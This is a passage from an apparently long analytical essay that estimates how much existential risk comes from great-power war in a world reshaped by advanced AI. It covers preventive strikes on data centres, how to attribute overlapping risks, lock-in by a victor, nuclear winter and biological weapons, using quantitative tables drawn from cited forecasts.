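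RAND later revised the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that the paper presents an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because leaders need to understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but war becomes more likely if they believe in it.

In September 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, urged the US government to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He called this the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war (*Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*). The arms analyst William Hartung called the idea extremely reckless and warned of war between two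 nuclear powers (华侨网, 2026, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*).

A think-tank report doesn't show that a government intends to attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union early in the nuclear age, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, but it attacked neither country. The United States has used force against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. This record supports RAND's low estimate for great powers, though the United States didn't think any of these countries might soon make US nuclear weapons useless.

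Sarah Kreps, also in the collection, argues that faster progress could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI, when governments don't know how far their rivals have got or how they would react. The United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises during a similar period of uncertainty between 1945 and 1962. Once developed, AGI could help leaders predict how an enemy would interpret their actions and so make fewer mistakes.

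At the 1.5% yearly war rate used earlier, doubling the rate for 15 years adds 16 percentage points to the chance of war, and doubling it for five years adds 6.7 points. Shortening the uncertain period therefore helps if the yearly danger stays the same. But if faster progress shortened the period to two years and quadrupled the usual rate, it would add 8.4 points, more than five years at double the rate. Kreps assumes that governments can observe one another's progress, but speed alone doesn't make this possible. Miles Brundage, who thinks a fast race is dangerous in itself, warns that a state that believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Kreps's argument is stronger than Brundage's only if faster progress comes with more openness, and companies and armed forces in a race have good reasons to hide their work.

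### Which risk to charge

Suppose the approach of advanced AI doubles the yearly chance of a great-power war, from 1.5% to 3%, for five years. The chance of war over the period rises from

$$1-e^{-0.015\times 5} = 7.2\% \quad\text{to}\quad 1-e^{-0.03\times 5} = 13.9\%.$$

Suppose each war has a 1% chance of ending humanity's potential through nuclear or biological weapons. This figure is invented and fairly high. If 2% of full-scale nuclear wars would end humanity's potential, as Ord estimates, half of all great-power wars would have to become full-scale nuclear wars to produce a 1% chance from nuclear weapons alone. With the 1% figure, the existential risk from nuclear and biological weapons is 0.139 percentage points, compared with 0.072 points if AI had no effect on the chance of war, so AI adds 0.067 points.

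Making war impossible would remove the whole 0.139 points, including the 0.067 points from catastrophes that need both AI and war. If nobody tried to build advanced AI, the same 0.067 points would disappear. Both figures are correct, but adding them gives 0.206 points, more than the total risk, because the sum counts those catastrophes twice. Epidemiologists have the same problem with lung cancers that smoking and asbestos cause together.

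The overlap is much larger once war's effect on AI risk is included. The breakdown below assumes that AI risk is 10% in peacetime, that advanced AI arrives at the end of the five years, and that a war before then doubles the odds of an AI catastrophe, which adds 8.2 percentage points to the risk. It ignores the small chance that two catastrophes would otherwise coincide.

| Part of the risk | Points | Disappears without war | Disappears without advanced AI |
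|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe at the peacetime level of risk | 10.00 | No | Yes |
| Nuclear or biological catastrophe in a war that would have happened anyway | 0.07 | Yes | No |
| Nuclear or biological catastrophe in a war that AI caused | 0.07 | Yes | Yes |
| Extra AI catastrophe because of war | 1.14 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 11.28 | 1.28 | 11.21 |

War's contribution is 1.28 points and AI's is 11.21. These add up to 12.49, which is 1.21 more than the total, because the 1.21 points that depend on both are counted twice. Splitting the overlap equally would make the shares add up to the total, but then neither share would measure how much risk would disappear if people prevented war or stopped building AI.

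A workable rule is to report war's full contribution, including wars that AI causes, and to state how much of it would disappear without advanced AI. In the example, war contributes 1.28 points, of which 1.21 also depend on AI. Anyone who adds the 1.28 to a separate figure for everything AI contributes should subtract the 1.21 once to avoid double counting. A nuclear catastrophe in a war that AI caused still belongs in the non-AI channel. It also helps to report the share of war's contribution that comes from wars AI caused, which is about half here because AI nearly doubled the chance of war.

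A war belongs in this category only if AI caused it, and an attack on AI infrastructure does not necessarily show that it did. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 as part of its conflict with the United States, but AI did not cause that conflict. Mueller makes the same point about Taiwan, where either side might attack the other's AI industry in a war that started for other reasons.

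A preventive war could also reduce AI risk, because it would target the machines that train AI. If war lowered the odds of an AI catastrophe by a fifth instead of doubling them, the extra AI risk in the table would fall from 1.14 points to −0.26. War's total contribution would then be −0.12 points, even though AI had made war more likely.

All these figures depend on how much AI changes the war rate, which nobody has measured. The table below keeps the five-year period and the 1% chance that a war ends in a nuclear or biological existential catastrophe.

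| AI's effect on the yearly chance of war | Chance of war in five years | Change in the chance of war (points) | Change in nuclear and biological existential risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it tenfold | 0.7% | −6.5 | −0.06 |
| None | 7.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Doubles it | 13.9% | +6.7 | +0.07 |
| Multiplies it by five | 31.3% | +24.0 | +0.24 |
| Multiplies it by ten | 52.8% | +45.5 | +0.46 |

Someone persuaded by Fearon and by RAND's low estimate should assume that AI has almost no effect on the risk of war, or perhaps that it doubles the risk, to allow for leaders who misjudge AI. Multiplying the risk by five or ten makes sense for someone who thinks governments will see superintelligence as a threat to their survival and will believe they can attack without starting a nuclear war.

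A short AI timeline reduces the risk of a war over AI much less than the risk of an unrelated war, which has little time to start. Doubling the rate of war for five years adds 6.7 percentage points to the chance of war whether the five years begin in 2027 or 2045, provided the great powers are at peace when they begin. If advanced AI is only a year away, the doubled rate adds only 1.5 points.

The 1.5% war rate may already include some of this danger, because Clare may have allowed for conflict over AI. If the rate averages 1.5% a year over the 24 years to 2050 and doubles for five of them, it is 2.48% in those five years and 1.24% in the others. AI then adds 5.7 points to the chance of war instead of 6.7. This correction is small, but if AI multiplied the rate by ten instead of two, the rate in the other years would fall to about 0.5%. Forecasters should therefore state whether their war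 rate already includes wars over AI.

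## War after advanced AI

A single war rate applied until 2100 covers two very different periods, before and after advanced AI. Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, put the chance of a conflict like a third world war at 45% over the 77 years to 2100, or about 0.8% a year at a constant rate. If advanced AI arrives at the end of 2036, 64 of the 74 years left in the century come after it. An estimator can exclude war risk in those years, assume today's rates continue, or model how the world would have changed.

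Keep the earlier example's 10% AI risk in peacetime, doubled odds of an AI catastrophe after a war, and 1% chance that a war is existential in some other way. With a war rate of 1.5% a year until arrival, wars before arrival contribute 1.28 percentage points. For the $T$ years after arrival, if $h$ is the yearly rate of war and $q$ the chance that a war is existential, the added risk is

$$0.89 \times \left(1 - e^{-hqT}\right),$$

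where 0.89 is the chance that humanity still has its potential when those years begin. All the rates in the table are invented.

| Treatment of the years after arrival | Yearly war rate | Chance that a war is existential | Added after arrival (points) | War's total contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop counting | Not counted | Not counted | 0 | 1.28 |
| Carry today's rates forward | 1.5% | 1% | 0.85 | 2.13 |
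| Changed world: wars become rare | 0.3% | 1% | 0.17 | 1.45 |
| Changed world: ten dangerous years, then rare wars | 3%, then 0.3% | 5%, then 1% | 1.46 | 2.74 |
| Changed world: lasting rivalry with worse weapons | 3% | 5% | 8.12 | 9.40 |

An estimate that counts only wars before advanced AI arrives is adequate for measuring how war affects AI development. Using it as a total for the century assumes that later wars add no existential risk. Extending today's rates past AI's arrival assumes that AI changes neither how often great powers fight nor how much damage they do, which is hard to believe of a technology that transforms military power. Modelling those changes requires more guesses, but readers can see the guesses and dispute them.

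The choice matters most on short timelines. If advanced AI arrived at the end of 2028, the estimate would be 0.27 points if we stopped counting then and 1.24 points if we carried today's rates forward. More than three quarters of the second figure would come from wars after AI's arrival.

New weapons may also arrive faster than Clare's model assumes, since it spreads their invention over the rest of the century. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade, unless countries agree to slow down. If invention depends on research effort rather than calendar time, most of those weapons could arrive within ten years of advanced AI, and governments would have far less time to adapt to each one.

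### Reasons to expect fewer wars

Great-power war needs at least two great powers, and AI might leave only one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how this could happen without any fighting. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The piece from Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates this with

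$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ sets the pace. If one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and they don't trade, the larger bloc has 86% by the time it has grown tenfold and 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

To outgrow the rest of the world, a country needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought suggests that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's, 1 to 3, by eight gives a share of 73%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

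The main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world is that others can copy its technology. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, and German workers would soon be using them to learn how to build robots in German factories. To prevent that, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop technology spreading, but is unsure whether any country would. RAND also treats the spread of technology as central to whether an early lead in AGI lasts, since rivals who can imitate and invest tend to catch up.

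Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a faster route to a single power, in which one project goes quickly from AGI to superintelligence and becomes a world government in practice. The project might disarm every other military without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Other countries could perhaps keep a balance of power by threatening war, or by withholding parts for chipmaking, until the project shared its AI. Even if this route ends in peace, the years just before that could be very dangerous, because excluded countries might attack first.

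Agreements might also prevent wars between powers that remain equal. AI might reduce the two main causes of war that Fearon identifies, commitment problems and private information. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could verifiably build a treaty's limits into their automated armed forces, or have a third party's AI enforce it. AI delegates could exchange military secrets while they negotiate, output only the final deal and forget the rest. Rendall and colleagues add that AGI could help monitor arms control.

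Treaties enforced by AI seem to me the best reason to expect fewer wars, because they would remove causes of war without requiring anyone to win. But rivals would have to trust the enforcement system, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. The same technology would also let a government bind itself to a threat. A state could make retaliation automatic and irrevocable, which might deter an attack or might turn a false alarm into a war that nobody could stop.

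Abundance is a weaker reason to expect less war. If cooperation made the world economy ten times larger, a country with 40% of it would have four times as much as if it controlled all of today's economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that leaders who understood this would care less about their share. They also cite evidence that richer societies spend more on safety and are less likely to go to war. However, Wei Dai, commenting on Clare's 2022 post, pointed out that invading a country for land or minerals is already no longer profitable in most cases. Countries still compete over status, ideology and security. Security depends on relative power, so a government that fears being outgrown cares about its share however rich it becomes.

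### Reasons to expect worse ones

MacAskill and Moorhouse think rapid technological progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe "for many years". Some of that risk comes from weapons, such as engineered pathogens that could spread faster than natural ones and kill nearly everyone they infect. Factories that build more factories could also multiply nuclear arsenals. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals but much more likely with arsenals orders of magnitude larger.

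They also calculate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. Their footnote gives each drone's dimensions as 4 × 4 × 2 cm but its volume as 16 cm³, half the correct figure. Once corrected, drones for today's population would still fit, but would just about fill the hangar. But storing that many drones is much easier than delivering them to eight billion people, and defenders would have AI too.

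Fast growth would also make the balance of power less stable. At 3% growth a year, a country one year behind an otherwise equal rival has an economy about 3% smaller. If output doubles every year, the same delay leaves it with half its rival's output. A country could lose the ability to defend itself between two elections, and each new technology would then renew the motive for preventive war.

Rendall and colleagues warn that automated forces would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Both sides could also expect to win, because AI power is harder to count than planes or missiles, and a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already hacked its systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a successful cyberattack on an automated army can let the attacker take control of it, not just disable it.

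War after advanced AI arrives could still lead to a loss of human control. Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI system that shares its designers' aims might not keep them, particularly if it has to compete with powerful systems that don't share them. A state losing a war might also remove restrictions it had kept for years. The table has no separate entry for this risk, so readers can account for it only through their choice of $q$.

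The list of great powers might also change. Stefan Schubert, another commenter on Clare's post, suggested that a small country with the right weapons could defeat one with a much larger economy. He named Britain, France and Israel as possible examples. An estimate that covers only wars between the United States, China, Russia and India could miss the most dangerous wars of the 2060s.

### Permanent rule by the victor

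A war could end humanity's potential even if most people survived it and AI worked exactly as its owners intended. In the poppinfresh model, Clare gave a 1% chance that a great-power war leads to a global totalitarian takeover, and a 1% chance that such a takeover is permanent:

$$1\% \times 1\% = 0.01\%, \text{ or 1 in 10,000, given a war.}$$

His demanding standard for permanence required no variation in values anywhere in the world and no hope of any in the future. Past dictatorships fell well short because dictators die, and because they need soldiers and officials who may turn against them.

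Advanced AI could remove both weaknesses. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe armies and bureaucracies that are completely loyal to one leader, surveillance that finds every dissenter, and AI systems whose values never change because the regime can keep restoring the same copy. If such technology makes a regime likely to be permanent, the second 1% is far too low. The first may also be too low, because a victor with a large lead in AI could disarm everyone else.

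| Chance of takeover, given war | Chance that it is permanent | Existential risk, given war | Risk if the chance of war is 35% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0035 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.035 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 1.75 |

In the last row, the risk from this pathway alone is as large as Ord's whole estimate of war's contribution. The pathway belongs in the AI channel because the outcome's permanence would depend on AI. But an AI risk figure that covers only loss of control omits it, whatever odds ratio is applied for war.

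The last column also isn't war's contribution yet, because someone could take over without a war. A country might outgrow the others, or a small group might use AI to stage a coup. If the chance of a permanent takeover is 5% with a war and 4% without one, a 35% chance of war contributes 0.35 percentage points. The contribution would be negative if a war stopped a tyranny that would otherwise have become permanent. Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, accepts that the long-term effects of World War II, which preceded a global wave of democratisation, were not unambiguously bad.

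Efforts to avoid war can increase existential risk if they make lock-in after a war more likely. Clare gives the example of a great power whose leaders care more than others about the long-term future. If they cut their military budget unilaterally, they may make war less likely but also make a worse government more likely to win one. Suppose the cut lowers the chance of war from 35% to 30%, and each war adds 4 percentage points of existential risk apart from lock-in. If the cut also doubles the chance of lock-in given a war, from Clare's estimate of 0.01% to 0.02%, total risk from war still falls from 1.40 to 1.21 points. But if the cut raises that chance from 2.5% to 4%, total risk rises from 2.28 to 2.40 points.

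Clare thought lock-in too unlikely to matter much in his 2022 model. Someone who expects AI to make lock-in easy can't dismiss it as quickly, although any government that wants a larger army could use the same argument to justify one. The argument applies only to policies that affect who wins, so it doesn't apply to a hotline that prevents accidental war without helping either side.

Dominance by one power would not always be an existential catastrophe. *AGI and World Government* favours a coalition of democracies under an explicitly temporary arrangement that its members would renegotiate after a fixed number of years. A victor that kept to such terms would leave humanity's future open, but nobody could force it to keep to them.

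### Whether the danger passes

Many people who think existential risk is high this century expect it to fall sharply afterwards. On this view, often called the "time of perils", humanity can expect a very long future if it survives a short dangerous period. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts that risk will fall this way, and argues that if it doesn't, a high estimate of risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it.

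In a simple model of the kind Thorstad uses, every century carries the same risk $r$ and is worth $v$ if humanity survives it. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is $v/r$. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ therefore gains

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

If war accounts for a tenth of this century's existential risk, as Ord thought, removing war's share is worth a tenth of a century, whether the total risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, removing it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the expected future is shorter, so the two effects cancel.

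Preventing war is worth much more if existential risk later falls sharply. With a risk of 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, removing the same tenth of this century's risk is worth 20 centuries. If later risk falls only to 1%, it is worth 2. If the 20% risk lasts for five centuries before dropping to 0.1%, it is worth about 8. So the case that preventing war is enormously important for the far future depends on risk becoming very low fairly soon. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) makes a related criticism of calculations that ignore background risk, the chance that something else ends humanity later.

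These views affect which rates to use after advanced AI arrives, but not the probability that war causes a catastrophe by 2100. Someone who expects the danger to pass almost immediately can use a low rate or stop counting the risk, while someone who shares Thorstad's doubts should keep counting it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's view is closest to the table's row with ten dangerous years, if better defences and agreements eventually become established.

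Settling space might not keep humanity safe, even if no single war could reach every settlement. In an analysis summarised in Forethought's *Our research*, Delaney and Taylor warn that nobody could punish a rogue colony across millions of light years, and that such a colony might trigger a disaster that spreads to every other colony. They propose sending a superintelligent "nightwatchman" with every probe to enforce a narrow set of rules. They list lock-in among the drawbacks. If a war's victor wrote the rules, the system that protected humanity from later wars could also make that victor's rule permanent.

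## Nuclear and biological risk from war when AI is safe or distant

If AI is safe, or arrives too late to matter, a great-power war could still end humanity's prospects through nuclear weapons or engineered disease. The risk is probably small, because even a war that killed billions of people would be unlikely to cause extinction or a permanent collapse. It is also hard to estimate. Defensible figures for a single great-power war range from about one in 10,000 to one in 100, and most of that range comes from uncertainty about engineered disease.

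### From war to nuclear winter

Nuclear explosions alone could not kill everyone. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* calculates that destroying every urban area on Earth would take about 175,000 weapons of 800 kilotons, the most common size on Russia's intercontinental missiles. The world has about 12,000 warheads of all sizes, and almost half of humanity lives outside urban areas. Lethal fallout would also miss much of the southern hemisphere.

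The more plausible route to extinction is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years. A great-power war would end humanity's potential this way only if someone used a nuclear weapon, the fighting grew into a large nuclear exchange, the fires caused a severe winter, and the survivors died out or never rebuilt.

For the first step, McGuire assumed a 5% chance that fighting between the United States and China would turn nuclear. Forecasts on the website Metaculus suggest a higher figure. According to 80,000 Hours, its users in March 2023 gave a 31% chance of at least one nuclear detonation in war by 2050. If half of those detonations happened in great-power wars, and the chance of such a war by then is one in three, nearly half of great-power wars would involve nuclear weapons. That seems too high, since many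 of them might be brief, but 5% looks low for great-power wars as a whole.

In 2024, Metaculus users put the yearly chance of a nuclear detonation as an act of war at 0.92% and of a nuclear exchange at 0.28%. On those estimates, roughly 30% of first uses would lead to an exchange, though an exchange can be small.

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated an 11% chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter, meaning one with at least 50 million tonnes of smoke. She expected both countries to aim mainly at missile silos and military bases, where there is much less to burn than in a city. Her first estimate was just under 1%, but it rose to 11% after she corrected some formulas and allowed for several bombs landing on the same large city. In the poppinfresh model, Clare lowered the figure to about 5% because scientists dispute the research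 behind it.

The dispute is mostly between two groups. 80,000 Hours found nine papers that estimate how much a nuclear war would cool the planet, and Alan Robock or Brian Toon had co-written six of them. Robock and Toon's models show that a war in which India and Pakistan detonate 100 small bombs would cool the planet by 1 to 2°C for three to ten years. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the same war and found cooling of 0 to 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. Critics suspect both sides of bias, because Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and Robock and Toon believe that fear of nuclear winter keeps the world safe.

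*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent National Academies review requested by Congress, describes four possible wars, ranging from a single detonation to 2,000 warheads. It assumes that countries would use about half of their arsenals, whereas some earlier studies assumed they would use everything. Plausible wars today are therefore far smaller than those scientists modelled in the 1980s.

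The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how much cooling each war would cause. It found that climate models are fairly reliable once someone specifies how much soot reaches the stratosphere, where it can stay for years. But researchers know little about what would burn in a modern city, how high the smoke would rise or how much of it rain would wash out, and even less about how governments and food markets would respond. The National Academies concluded that these gaps prevent precise estimates and recommended that US agencies support systematic comparisons of different models. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) still describes scientists as divided. The National Academies review is a good reason to distrust the most extreme Cold War scenarios, but it gives no estimate to replace the 11% or the 5%.

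### Whether the survivors would recover

A severe winter would probably cause the worst famine in history, but famine would have to kill almost everybody to cause extinction. Rodriguez examined three disasters in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. She thought extinction within a generation was exceedingly unlikely if a disaster killed half of humanity but left buildings and climate intact. She thought it was very unlikely if the disaster killed 90%, destroyed infrastructure and caused something like a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if it killed 99.99% and left 800,000 people alive. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

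Leftover food and goods would keep some survivors alive for one to ten years, during which they could learn to farm or fish. She estimates that one to two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and many of them would know how to feed themselves without modern supply chains. Only 100 to 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the Earth. The survivors would also be scattered, so a drought or an outbreak that wiped out one group would leave others untouched.

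Rodriguez illustrates the last point with 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is

$$0.99^{800} \approx 0.03\%, \text{ or about 1 in 3,000.}$$

The result assumes that the groups' fates are independent, as she acknowledges. If there is a 1% chance that a single cause kills every group, the risk of extinction is at least 1%, about thirty times higher. Nuclear winter would affect all the groups, but unevenly. Models suggest that people in much of the southern hemisphere would survive even a very large war, and one study found that New Zealand could probably still feed itself.

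Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on a 2007 study, estimated the chance that nobody would survive the study's worst case, in which 150 million tonnes of soot enter the atmosphere, at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. This low estimate is significant because he belongs to the more pessimistic group of modellers.

Extinction is only part of existential risk, and much less is known about the rest. Rodriguez's analysis does not cover the chance that survivors remain stuck at a low level of technology forever. Clare guesses that humanity would eventually rebuild, but that it might take a very long time while other dangers threatened the survivors. The United States could pay for much of western Europe's recovery after World War II because its own economy was intact, but a larger war might leave no country able to do that. Few people have studied whether humanity would recover. 80,000 Hours'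 *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on this than anyone else, which means that much of the confidence in recovery depends on one person's work.

The table multiplies the steps together. The last row of inputs is mostly guesswork, because it includes unrecovered collapse.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
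| Nuclear use, given a great-power war | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Large exchange, given nuclear use | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Severe nuclear winter, given a large exchange | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| Extinction or unrecovered collapse, given a severe winter | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| Existential catastrophe, given a great-power war | 0.0000005% | 0.003% | 0.25% |

Choosing the low or high value at every step exaggerates the range, since few people would be extremely optimistic or pessimistic about all four steps. The middle column may be too low, because civilisation could collapse without a severe winter. Rodriguez's central estimate was about 31 million tonnes of smoke, well below her threshold for "severe", and she thought even this would kill between 36% and 96% of humanity. If one in 1,000 large exchanges without a severe winter led to permanent collapse, the middle figure would rise by about 0.006 percentage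 points, to three times its current value.

The table is also least reliable for people who expect AI to be distant, because they have to consider wars fought with the arsenals of the 2060s or 2070s. China had about 500 warheads in 2024, more than double its 2020 total, and US defence analysts think it could have 1,500 by 2035. Metaculus users gave a 20% chance that the world will have fewer than 50 nuclear weapons by 2075, and about a 10% chance that it will have more than 500,000. Tension tends to lead to both large arsenals and war, so a nuclear war late in the century is more likely to follow a build-up than a period of disarmament.

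### Why Ord's figure is ten times higher

Ord's estimate of existential risk from nuclear war is 0.1% over a century, while 80,000 Hours now puts it at about 0.01%. They don't disagree about how likely a terrible nuclear war is. If anything, 80,000 Hours is more pessimistic, with a chance of about one in ten that nuclear war kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100. Ord gave a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. These are not quite the same event, but they are close enough to compare:

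$$\text{Ord: } 5\% \times 2\% = 0.1\%, \qquad \text{80,000 Hours: } 10\% \times 0.1\% = 0.01\%.$$

The 0.1% in the second calculation follows from 80,000 Hours' other two figures. Ord's estimate of the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end humanity's potential is therefore about twenty times 80,000 Hours' estimate for a war that kills a tenth of humanity.

Most of that difference probably comes from indirect effects, such as a weakened civilisation later succumbing to something else. 80,000 Hours' older profile, *Nuclear war*, put the direct existential risk below 0.01% and the indirect risk about ten times higher, for a total close to Ord's. In its newer profile, 80,000 Hours guesses that indirect effects are no more likely than direct ones to cause an existential catastrophe. It argues that a society recovering from nuclear war might be more vulnerable to pandemics and warlords,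 but might also be more careful and develop dangerous technology more slowly.

That argument is a good reason to be unsure whether the indirect effects are harmful on balance, but a weaker reason to treat them as small, because a large harm and a large benefit could both be plausible. Still, one indirect effect depends on AI. Nuclear war might leave worse governments in charge just before AI makes their values permanent. Someone who expects AI to be distant should give this effect less weight, which moves their estimate towards the lower figure.

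Other estimates leave the question open. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.07% chance that nuclear war reduces the population below 5,000 by 2100, and the median expert gave 0.55%. The geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very low answers than a simple average does, yields 0.03% for superforecasters and 0.08% for experts. Switching from the median to the geometric mean therefore lowers the experts' estimate by a factor of seven, almost as large a difference as the one between Ord and 80,000 Hours. The tournament's question also excludes a permanent collapse with more than 5,000 survivors.

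The highest figure that 80,000 Hours lists is 0.3% a year, or about 20% by 2100, from David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters. The profile lists it as a chance of existential catastrophe, but Aird records it as the share of humanity's long-term potential lost each year. That share could include lasting harm much milder than a permanent collapse, so the figure is not directly comparable with Ord's.

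Great-power war accounts for only some of the nuclear risk, because countries such as India and Pakistan could fight a nuclear war without any of the largest powers. 80,000 Hours attributes half of the risk to a major conflict. That share is a guess, but it would have to be badly wrong to matter as much as the tenfold gap.

### Biological weapons

A disease can spread to places that no one attacked, including the southern refuges that would probably survive a nuclear winter. Producing one also takes far less industry than building a nuclear arsenal. Biological weapons could therefore account for more of war's existential risk than nuclear weapons, even though they have killed far fewer people in modern wars than conventional weapons.

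War could increase the danger before anyone intends to use a biological weapon. Governments that fear defeat may start or expand secret biological weapons programmes. 80,000 Hours notes that these weapons might deter an enemy much more cheaply than nuclear ones, and would be harder for other countries to detect. Each new programme means more people handling dangerous pathogens. The Soviet programme leaked agents even in peacetime, and a wartime laboratory might have less experienced staff or come under attack.

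Deliberate use is harder to explain, since a contagious weapon could also kill the attacker's own people. Clare gives the example of a great power facing catastrophic defeat that releases a pathogen in a desperate attempt to win. Its leaders might wrongly think that a vaccine or closed borders would protect them. Or they might choose an agent that doesn't spread between people, such as anthrax, which could be devastating but would be very unlikely to threaten humanity. So a high chance of biological warfare does not by itself imply a high existential risk.

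Hostility also weakens the rules against these weapons. In 2022 Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, after the invasion of Ukraine had worsened relations with the West. Because no great powers were fighting each other, that harm counts as an effect of tension rather than fighting. Fighting could add to the harm, though some of its effects could reduce the risk. Wartime travel restrictions could slow an outbreak, and frightened governments might spend more on vaccines and detection.

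Numerical estimates of biological risk vary far more than those of nuclear risk. Aird collected the following figures, which include the median from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and estimates by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Pamlin and Armstrong, and James Fodor.

| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | By 2120 | 3.3% |
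| Conference median, 2008 | Extinction from the single biggest engineered pandemic | By 2100 | 2% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017 | Existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism | One year | 0.00019% |
| Fodor, 2020 | Extinction from engineered pandemics | 100 years | 0.0002% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or unrecovered collapse from synthetic biology | 100 years | 0.0001% |

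Millett and Snyder-Beattie's yearly figure comes to about 0.02% over a century, so the century figures range from 0.0001% to 3.3%, a factor of more than 30,000. Differences in definition can't explain most of that range. Fodor published his figure as a reply to Ord's, and the two differ about 17,000-fold, though Fodor's covers only extinction and Ord's covers all existential catastrophes. Fodor also warned readers not to take his numbers very seriously and said he gave them mainly to show how strongly he disagreed with Ord.

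Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate is the closest to this question because it covers deliberate attacks. However, it combines attacks by armies and terrorists and does not specify who is at war with whom. It also predates recent progress in biotechnology and AI.

The 2022 tournament gives newer figures, but for a much milder outcome. Superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and experts gave 3.8%. If one in 100 such pandemics were existential, the existential risk would be 0.018% and 0.038%, close to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's result. If one in three were, the experts' figure would be about 1.3%. Evidence on how societies survive disasters supports the lower proportion for natural diseases, but it may be a poor guide to a pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible.

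### When safe AI still helps to make weapons

People who put AI risk at 0.1% usually mean that humans are very unlikely to lose control of AI. They may still expect AI to become extremely useful to scientists, including those in weapons programmes. An AI that follows its operators' instructions perfectly would help a government at war develop a pathogen if asked, unless something prevented it. AI could therefore still affect war's existential risk even if AI risk in this sense is low.

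A long AI timeline doesn't remove the problem either. Software that is good only at biology could arrive decades before advanced AI, so someone who expects advanced AI in 2080 still has to consider how such software might be used in a war in 2050.

MacAskill and Moorhouse described fears about new biological weapons in 2025, and Rendall and colleagues reported such fears in 2026. These are reasons to take seriously the risk that a government at war would cause a pandemic. But they are arguments and expert judgments, and neither work includes a multiplier for that risk.

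AI may also have less effect on the biological risk from governments than on the risk from terrorists. A great power can already hire expert biologists, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme without AI, so help with routine laboratory work would matter less to a state than to an amateur. AI would matter more to a state if it could design agents that no human expert could. It could also help defenders detect outbreaks or develop vaccines quickly.

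Suppose a great-power war has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe without AI's help, half from nuclear weapons and half from biological weapons. If AI makes the biological part ten times larger, the total rises to 0.55%. If AI makes biological defence perfect, the total falls only to 0.05%, because the nuclear part remains. For a reader who considers these outcomes equally likely, the estimate is their average, 0.3%, or three times the starting figure. Uncertainty about whether AI helps attackers or defenders is therefore a reason to raise the estimate.

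The extra biological risk belongs in the non-AI channel, but anyone whose AI risk figure already includes deliberate misuse should count AI-designed pathogens only once.

### A range for a great-power war

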